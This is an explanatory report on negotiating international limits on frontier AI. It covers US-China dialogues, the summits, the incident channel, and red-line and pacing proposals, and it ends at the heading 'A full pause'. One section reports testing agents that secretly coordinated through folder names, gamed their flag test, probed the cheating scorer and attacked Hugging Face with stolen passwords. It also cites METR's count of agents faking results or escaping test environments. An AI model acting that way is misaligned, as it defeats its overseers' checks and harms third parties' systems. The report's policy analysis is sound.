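# How national leaders could negotiate limits on AI with other governments

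## What would governments limit, and why would one country's limits not be enough?

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would be agreements between governments to restrict how their companies, laboratories and armed forces develop or use the most advanced AI. The nearest precedent is nuclear arms control, in which rival states limited their own weapons and let the other side check that they were complying. Discussion centres on the United States and China because companies there build almost all of the leading models. Most proposals target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. These models answer questions and write software, and when run as "agents" they carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

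### How a frontier model is made

The process starts with AI chips, processors built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. A few firms design them, led by the American company Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections they need to work together on one calculation.

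That calculation is called training. A model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. For weeks or months, the chips process huge quantities of text and other data, compare the model's predictions with the actual data, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

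The result is a file of weights small enough to fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Most of the expense is in building this first copy. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can then run thousands of copies of the model at once.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that capacity. So 32,000 such chips running for three months (about 8 million seconds) would do 32,000 × 4×10^14 × 8×10^6, or about 10^26 operations. A run of that size needs a large building and tens of megawatts of power, which makes compute an attractive thing for a treaty to count. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can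 produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

Few companies can pay for this, and the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. They can raise the money and buy the best chips. The US government has restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers are some months behind. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, looked only at hacking skills. It reported that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched leading models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Both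 comparisons use only released models. American companies also run unreleased ones internally, so the real gap may be wider.

### The dangers that leaders cite

Misuse is the most familiar danger. Criminals or hostile states could use a capable model to break into computer systems or to help make a biological weapon. The evidence is stronger for hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of hacking task a model could finish on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five months. On biology, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes models that beat PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they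 previously could not do. These results still fall short of showing that a novice could make a weapon.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. This has not happened on any large scale, and the House of Lords Library, which briefs British legislators, describes its likelihood, nature and timing as highly uncertain. However, there is a detailed record of AI agents doing something on a large scale that nobody had asked for.

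In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the three researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

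OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. One agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the folder names of a shared software store, and roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They also wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working passwords on the open internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, and by early on 12 July they had reached private databases and code. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the activity as out of bounds and unethical.

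This was not loss of control by the definition above. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The events before the attack are perhaps more worrying. OpenAI had already discovered agents abusing the same software store. It paused some of its tests, wiped the messages and approved a restart on 7 July, but the agents were communicating again within about a day.

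OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted, and by OpenAI's own account the agents' intrusion into its systems continued after those dates. The investigators had six days on site, could not query the main model involved, and relied for much of their reading on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The attack was not an isolated incident. METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

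Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement, is the danger that has risen fastest on the political agenda in 2026. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), compares it to asking a model for a better child, then asking that child for its own child, so that after a few generations the descendants may be quite unlike the original. AI works much faster than human researchers, so each step they hand over to it could shorten the time needed to build the next generation. OpenAI, quoted in Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*, describes the risk that people could end up nominally supervising research they no longer understand.

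How close AI is to improving itself depends partly on the definition. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that some companies count any help from AI in improving models, while others count only full autonomy. By the looser definition, self-improvement is years old, since programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. Anthropic reported something in between that month. It said its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. METR later estimated that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics answered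 that Anthropic had redacted much of the underlying data, and that its spending on compute was growing even faster, which might explain the speed-up without any self-improvement. Zittrain thinks people are "deluded or selling something" if they offer a firm timetable.

The most prominent official warning so far, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), has the same mixture of alarm and doubt. The institute's two directors dated it 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. Burnham, the British prime minister, read parts of it to a committee of MPs, and one of them, Byrne (2026), provides the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, but that how far it would go was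 "highly uncertain". They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They stated without hedging, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham went further than the passages he read out and spoke of a tipping point. The letter makes a case for precaution, because the directors do not know whether control will fail and know of nothing that would reliably prevent it.

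### What a limit could apply to

A government that accepted this case would still have to decide what to restrict. The main candidates are these:

- AI chips. Governments could cap how many advanced chips a company or country may own, make owners register them, or restrict sales. Chips are physical objects from a handful of factories, but the same chips also serve medicine, science and ordinary business.
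- Training compute. A rule could forbid any training run above, say, 10^26 operations, or require a permit for it. As methods improve, a fixed ceiling lets through more capable models every year.
- Capabilities. A rule could bar models that can mount a serious cyberattack unaided or give real help with a biological weapon, however little compute went into them. This aims at the danger itself, but a developer may have to build the model before anyone can test it.
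- The rate of progress. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for this; he is the chief executive of Anthropic.
- Particular uses. Companies could go on building models but not, for instance, let AI direct the development of its own successors without effective human control.
- Military use. States could keep AI out of certain decisions, the launch of nuclear weapons being the obvious one. Armed forces are also the institutions least likely to welcome inspectors.

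An agreement could combine several of these limits. As a rough rule, limits on chips and compute are the easiest for outsiders to count but the least precisely targeted, and the limits closest to the actual harm are the hardest to check.

### Why one country may not be able to do it alone

A national limit binds only the developers within that country's reach, and most governments can reach very few. In PoliticsHome, a British legislator announced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on UK soil. Such a law would cover Google DeepMind's London laboratories but barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which is why the bill also calls for a worldwide prohibition. A purely American limit, by contrast, would bind most of the leading developers.

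If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese companies continued at their present pace, the American lead of four to seven months would become a deficit of five to eight. If American companies instead slowed to half speed, their lead would last eight to fourteen months, giving them only four to seven extra months for safety work before Chinese companies caught up. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, the United States cannot gain that much time on its own without losing its lead.

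The calculation assumes that Chinese developers could keep up their pace with nobody ahead to follow, which is doubtful. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry has not proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If copying accounts for much of China's progress, an American slowdown would slow China too, and a limit in the United States alone would achieve more than the calculation implies.

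Even a country that did not mind losing the lead would still be exposed to AI systems built elsewhere. Z.ai, for example, publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and users can then remove its safety controls. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a guardrail after that. A dangerous capability that one government forbids at home could arrive from abroad a few months later. If developers lost control of a system and nobody could stop it, it would threaten every country, including the one that built it. Rivals therefore share an interest in preventing this, although each may still fear being the only one to hold back.

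### The case against limits

US President Donald Trump rejects most of this reasoning. He has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, and in September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the country that leads in AI will also lead in military and economic power, then a limit that does not bind China is worse than having no limit.

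*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a more detailed objection. It warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to treat any use of AI in AI research as suspect, though the practice is long established, and to block progress in fields such as biomedicine, which would also harm economic growth and national security. The losses could be large. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if so, each year of delay would also harm people. Others doubt the danger. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that experiments in having AI train and improve new AI had so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps, according to Mint. Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing by companies that are about to sell shares.

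Even *Iron Makes Iron*, which opposes much broader limits, supports worldwide laws to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. A limit on that use alone might win over people who would fight a cap on compute.

Whatever governments limited, each would need a way to check that the others had done the same. This checking, called verification, could involve counting chips, visiting data centres, or examining what the chips there are calculating. Breakout means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. When the lead is only months, a few months of undetected training might be enough to gain that advantage.

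## What have national leaders agreed about AI so far?

By early December 2026, national leaders had made political commitments on AI, meaning promises between governments that are not legally binding, and had arranged to keep talking. None had agreed with another to cap the capabilities of AI models, the compute that goes into them or the number of AI chips a country may own. The most concrete agreement is a planned channel through which the United States and China would tell each other about serious AI incidents. The most ambitious agreement, on military decisions, is known only from one American official's account of a conversation.

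### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain convened the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, at Bletchley Park. Three more followed.

| Summit | What the participants put in writing | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, with both the United States and China among them, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Nothing, since the declaration sets no specific duty |
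| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would not accept, and to hold back any model they could not keep below it. 27 countries and the EU, but not China, promised to work on shared risk thresholds | Whether each company has published its policy, though hardly whether it follows it |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused | Very little |
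| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed voluntary cooperation, largely on spreading the benefits of AI | Very little |

More countries signed the summit declarations as the texts focused less on AI's dangers. The closest thing to a limit was a promise that companies made at Seoul. One of them was Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, so at least one leading Chinese company has accepted in principle that some models should not be built or released. No government agreed to enforce the promise. At Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that the declaration required little.

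### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials also met separately in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on it. The two sides issued no joint statement and never announced a second session.

Six months later, in Lima, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. The agreement covers only the decision itself, not the software that might detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, even though such software could shape a president's choice while formally leaving it to him. Nobody outside a country's nuclear command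 can check whether the country is keeping the promise.

Still, the Lima statement is the best-documented commitment about AI that American and Chinese leaders have made to each other, and it is a useful standard for judging what came in 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. The practical results for AI came four months later.

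### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, just before Xi's visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

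On 25 September, the American government published its list of results from talks with China in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the AI passage, which is only a few lines long. The two countries created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which officials would discuss the technology's potential benefits and risks. They would hold the next exchange by November 2026, and they agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI, so the dialogue isn't limited to systems far more capable than people.

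CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments both announced the channel and faster work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The Chinese version of the AI outcome, as reported in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), has the same items as the American one: a channel, a dialogue about risks and benefits, and a next session in November.

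The American and Chinese accounts differ in two ways, and the less substantive difference is in terminology. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump later said that Xi liked it, but Chinese official and media accounts still use the ordinary Chinese and English terms for AI.

The other concerns where the talks belong. The White House presents the SI Dialogue as a new institution. China's Commerce Ministry, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described the September session as part of the eighth round of the two countries' regular trade talks and said that follow-up would stay within that framework. The ministry also called the session the first AI dialogue, but it was the first only within the trade talks, since the two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier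 He Lifeng, both economic officials, led the session. It helps that they meet often and have their presidents' confidence, but if trade relations broke down, the AI talks could break down too.

### What counts as an incident, and who would answer?

Reporters compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, but so far it is less developed than that comparison suggests. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet also does not specify which agencies would run it, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) noted. The closest thing to an official definition is Bessent's remark before the summit, also reported by Arab48, that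 the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Several American specialists suggested definitions of an AI incident in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders.

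These definitions would lead to different decisions in a real case, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Triolo's test would probably have required the United States to notify China, because agents broke into computers in one of the two countries. Chan's test probably would not have, because the agents reached private data and code but shut down nothing that people depended on. Sisson's first category plainly includes the attack, but it does not specify how serious an accident must be before one government tells the other. A low threshold would produce many reports, and each could reveal something about an American company's unreleased models. With a high threshold, the governments might not use the channel until after the damage had occurred.

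A more basic obstacle is that a government can pass on only what it knows, and in July the companies were the first to know. Triolo argues that both governments would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. He would also want dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Neither government has publicly named such a team. A channel between two countries also would not directly help a third, such as Australia, which VOA says later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

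Even so, the channel is easier to check than anything else on this list. Each side can send a test message and see whether someone competent replies. After a public incident, each will also know whether the other got in touch.

### Did the dialogue meet again in November?

In a New York speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a fuller agenda for the next session. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". This would move the talks from reporting accidents towards preventing them. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri similarly suggested in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

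*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN, said the two sides had agreed to meet on 27 November. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the meeting took place or announced a result. Officials may have met quietly, or the meeting may have been delayed without either side considering this a breach, because accounts of the deadline differ. The White House wrote "by November", while UDN described an agreement to meet in the fourth quarter, which ends in December. If the two sides do not meet by the end of the year, the Dialogue will have missed its only deadline.

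### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* carries his words, and they contain three different versions of it:

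- People should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If a drone picked and attacked a target by itself during a small raid, it would break the first version but probably not the other two, because the raid isn't a major action. If a general ordered an invasion and software then chose thousands of targets with nobody reviewing them, the first version would forbid it and the second probably would too. The third might allow it, since a person launched the operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raised the same problem from the commander's side, asking whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether someone would have to confirm every strike.

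The Chinese account is more cautious. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions. It also presents the statement about AI as Xi's view, whereas it describes a planned "action plan" for the wider relationship as agreed by both sides.

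Washington had published no account of its own when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA reported the following week that none of the written statements released after the talks included the military understanding. The leaders were willing to put other commitments in writing. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

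Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish it before their armed forces had decided what it meant. Or Bessent may have made a general exchange about human control sound firmer than it was. The public evidence doesn't settle which. Beijing has not openly contradicted Bessent, though that is weak support for his account, and what he described would be a natural extension of what Xi had already accepted for nuclear weapons in Lima. But the only public account of the Shenzhen discussion is Bessent's recollection, whereas the Lima commitment was recorded in two matching texts.

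Compliance would be hard to verify even if the agreement were well written. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Both countries' armed forces also have reasons to hand more over to machines. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent does. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. If they do, a person would still be involved in every decision but would have little influence on it.

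### What Trump and Xi want

Trump's statements on regulation look contradictory. Before the September summit he opposed new rules that might slow AI down, and at the White House meeting he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In Shenzhen he said that the United States was against "any form of globalist regulation". Then, after the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November, at the White House, he said that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore create "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

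These positions can be reconciled. Trump rejects rules written by an international body and anything that would make the United States lose its lead, but he seems willing to consider an arrangement with Xi that does neither. Bessent made the same distinction when CNBC asked how a military understanding fitted with an AI race. He said the United States "must stay ahead", but that keeping a person involved in major operations had nothing to do with competition. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, interprets the American position in much the same way, as an attempt to manage risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage.

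On this reading, Trump would accept incident reports and an exchange of testing methods. He would probably not accept a cap on training compute, and pacing would be difficult for him because it is designed to slow whichever country is ahead. This is a guess, since he changes his mind. His language did shift between September and November, but KJZZ reported that he was under pressure over technology outages at home at the time, so the shift may not last.

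Xi's public position is steadier and less specific. He says that AI should stay under human control and that the two powers should talk to each other about its risks. China has also wanted international institutions to play a larger part, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. None of this is an offer to limit Chinese developers. Xi has not said whether "human control" means a strict rule against AI systems that build their own successors or only that a person remains formally responsible.

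China's position on nuclear talks suggests how it might respond to a proposed cap on AI. Global Times described three-way nuclear negotiations as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. A country behind in AI could likewise object to a limit that preserved its rival's lead.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. At a panel reported by VOA, he said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country views the risks. If they are right, the Dialogue's main use for now is to prepare officials for a negotiation that neither president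 has yet ordered.

### The G20 and the United Nations

As of 5 December, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. The United States, which holds the G20 presidency this year, has asked the group to create no new bodies for AI. That request fits Trump's objection to global regulation and makes the summit unlikely to produce an international AI agency or a permanent G20 forum. The two presidents could still announce something about their joint guardrails alongside the summit.

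Governments have created two bodies on AI at the United Nations over American objections. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. It also established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers.

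Neither body can restrict anyone. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI, the subject on which Bessent reported agreement in Shenzhen. Its findings could still be useful to negotiators, because governments that disagree about how likely loss of control is will struggle to agree on a remedy, and smaller countries have no testing institute of their own to consult. But those findings matter most in the country with jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, and they will carry less weight there if its government regards the panel as illegitimate.

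### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed going further with an international agreement on guardrails for advanced AI, which he calls the Manchester Compact. He is aiming for November 2027, four years after the Bletchley summit. He bases his argument on the AI Security Institute's warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

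Britain has some standing to negotiate limits on AI. It brought the United States and China together for talks in 2023, and its government's AI institute tests the leading models, so British officials know more about these systems than officials in most other countries. Britain may also find it easier to propose rules because it isn't a contender in the AI race. But it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, complaining that the text was too vague on global governance and national security.

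British law reaches so few frontier developers that a compact without the United States and China would bind hardly any of the companies that concern Burnham. Trump's comments after Shenzhen leave a slight chance of a compact that includes both countries, but he described a deal between "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi. Burnham would have to persuade both men that a wider agreement adds something to a bilateral one. It could, for instance, stop a company from moving its work to a country outside the deal.

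The date is a problem too. If models' hacking skills kept improving at the pace the AI Security Institute measured in February, the length of task they could complete alone would more than quadruple between now and November 2027. A compact that named particular capabilities in its first draft might be out of date by the time leaders signed it. Yet eleven months is very little time for diplomats to define limits, agree on how to check them and bring in two rivals who have so far agreed on only a few lines about a communication channel. Burnham could meet his date with another declaration like Bletchley's. An agreement that restricted what developers build would probably take longer, unless Washington and Beijing had already negotiated most of it between themselves.

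## What international limits have been proposed?

Campaigners, company heads and researchers have proposed international agreements that range from a short list of forbidden uses to a halt that could last decades. The stronger proposals would do more to prevent loss of control if states obeyed them, but inspectors would need much more information to check whether states were complying.

### Red lines

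In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to back the agreement with working enforcement. The organisers left the final list to governments but gave examples, which include uses of AI, such as handing it nuclear launch decisions, and behaviours of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission.

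An agreement of this kind would bind every government that signed it and, through national law, the companies in that government's territory. It should be easier to sign than any cap because it would not restrict most AI development. Compliance would be hard to check, however. Testers can put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it copies itself, but only if the developer hands over the model. Forbidden uses inside an army or an intelligence service would mostly go undetected.

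The wording of a red line matters as much as verifying compliance with it. A red line against malicious hacking with AI would not clearly cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. A red line against AI systems breaking into computers without authorisation would cover it, but some security researchers would need an exemption.

Supporters can answer that even with a limit nobody can verify, officials know what their own government has ruled out and other states have grounds for complaint. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites the Lima statement on nuclear decisions as a precedent. That statement did not end the rivalry between the United States and China, nor was it meant to. As of 5 December, the campaigners' deadline is less than four weeks away and no such agreement between governments is in sight.

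### Amodei's lower levels: biological weapons and testing

Most of the plan Amodei published in September 2026 concerns companies and governments in democracies, but he also wants those governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, describes this part as four ascending levels of agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the four levels as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause.

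The biological ban would require the least of either country. A 1972 convention already commits both not to make biological weapons, so the ban would add a duty on AI developers to stop their models from helping anyone else make them. An inspector could check a model by asking it dangerous questions. This works while the company runs the model on its own computers, but achieves little for a model whose weights anyone can download.

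ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes screening the orders that laboratories place with specialist companies for custom DNA, since this is where a design becomes a physical object. Before filling an order, a company would compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then ship, delay or refuse the order. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so if only the United States required screening, customers could order elsewhere. The burden would fall on DNA providers and hardly affect AI developers. An inspector could test compliance by placing suspicious orders.

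One careless supplier could still defeat the system, and AI may help people design harmful sequences that match nothing in a database. Screening customers as well as sequences reduces the second problem but doesn't solve it. The United States would also have to act at home first. The Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's screening framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one, but had not released it when ChinaTalk wrote about it.

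At the next level, both governments would have developers test powerful models before release for hacking ability, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Bessent's plan to discuss testing practice with China is probably the closest officials have come to any of Amodei's levels. Inspectors would have to know that the tests took place, that the released model was the one tested, and what counted as a pass. Even companies have not agreed on what counts as a pass. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading developers have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

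Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory tests and risk reports within the United States but does not know how to write a reporting rule that an unwilling company could not game. A rival government would be harder to hold to the spirit of a rule than a domestic company. Tests required only before release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule about release would not have prevented the attack. Amodei's November proposals for American law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would extend the checks to training and internal use. An agreement with China could do the same, but it would require far more intrusive inspection.

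### A speed limit on self-improvement

Under the speed limit, the two governments would agree on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. It is the first of these terms that would deliberately slow anyone down. Amodei bases the idea on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles.

Sinha thinks the comparison fails because satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Governments could instead cap an input, such as the compute a company uses for AI research, though Sinha reports that Amodei admits such limits may be "gameable". A company could record research as customer work or find methods that need less compute.

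Amodei's November proposals include a more concrete version, under which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to help build later ones. He suggests this for American law, but two countries could adopt the same rule. An inspector would then need to know when the company finished the model and what it used the model for during the wait. A completion date is easier to check than a rate of progress, but someone would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and the company would hold the records.

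In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how long the wait would delay automation. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In his model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the United States could absorb much of the delay alone within its lead of four to seven months, but it would gain far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

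To address the problem of checking, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside the companies, with nearly the same access as employees. Sinha objects that these evaluators would work at the invitation of the company they examine, whereas a bank examiner works for the supervisor. Checking would be harder between rival states because the other government would have to trust the evaluators. It is hard to picture Anthropic giving badges and laptops to inspectors chosen by Beijing, or DeepSeek giving them to inspectors chosen by Washington.

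Some researchers recommend preparing for a limit before asking anyone to accept one. The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress also wants the two countries to use that dialogue to explore pacing. Both organisations draw on an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to support international pacing. More than 1,300 had signed it by July 2026. The signatories did not define how pacing would work, which probably made the letter easier to sign. Sinha similarly complains that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours without naming a rate of progress they would accept.

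### A full pause

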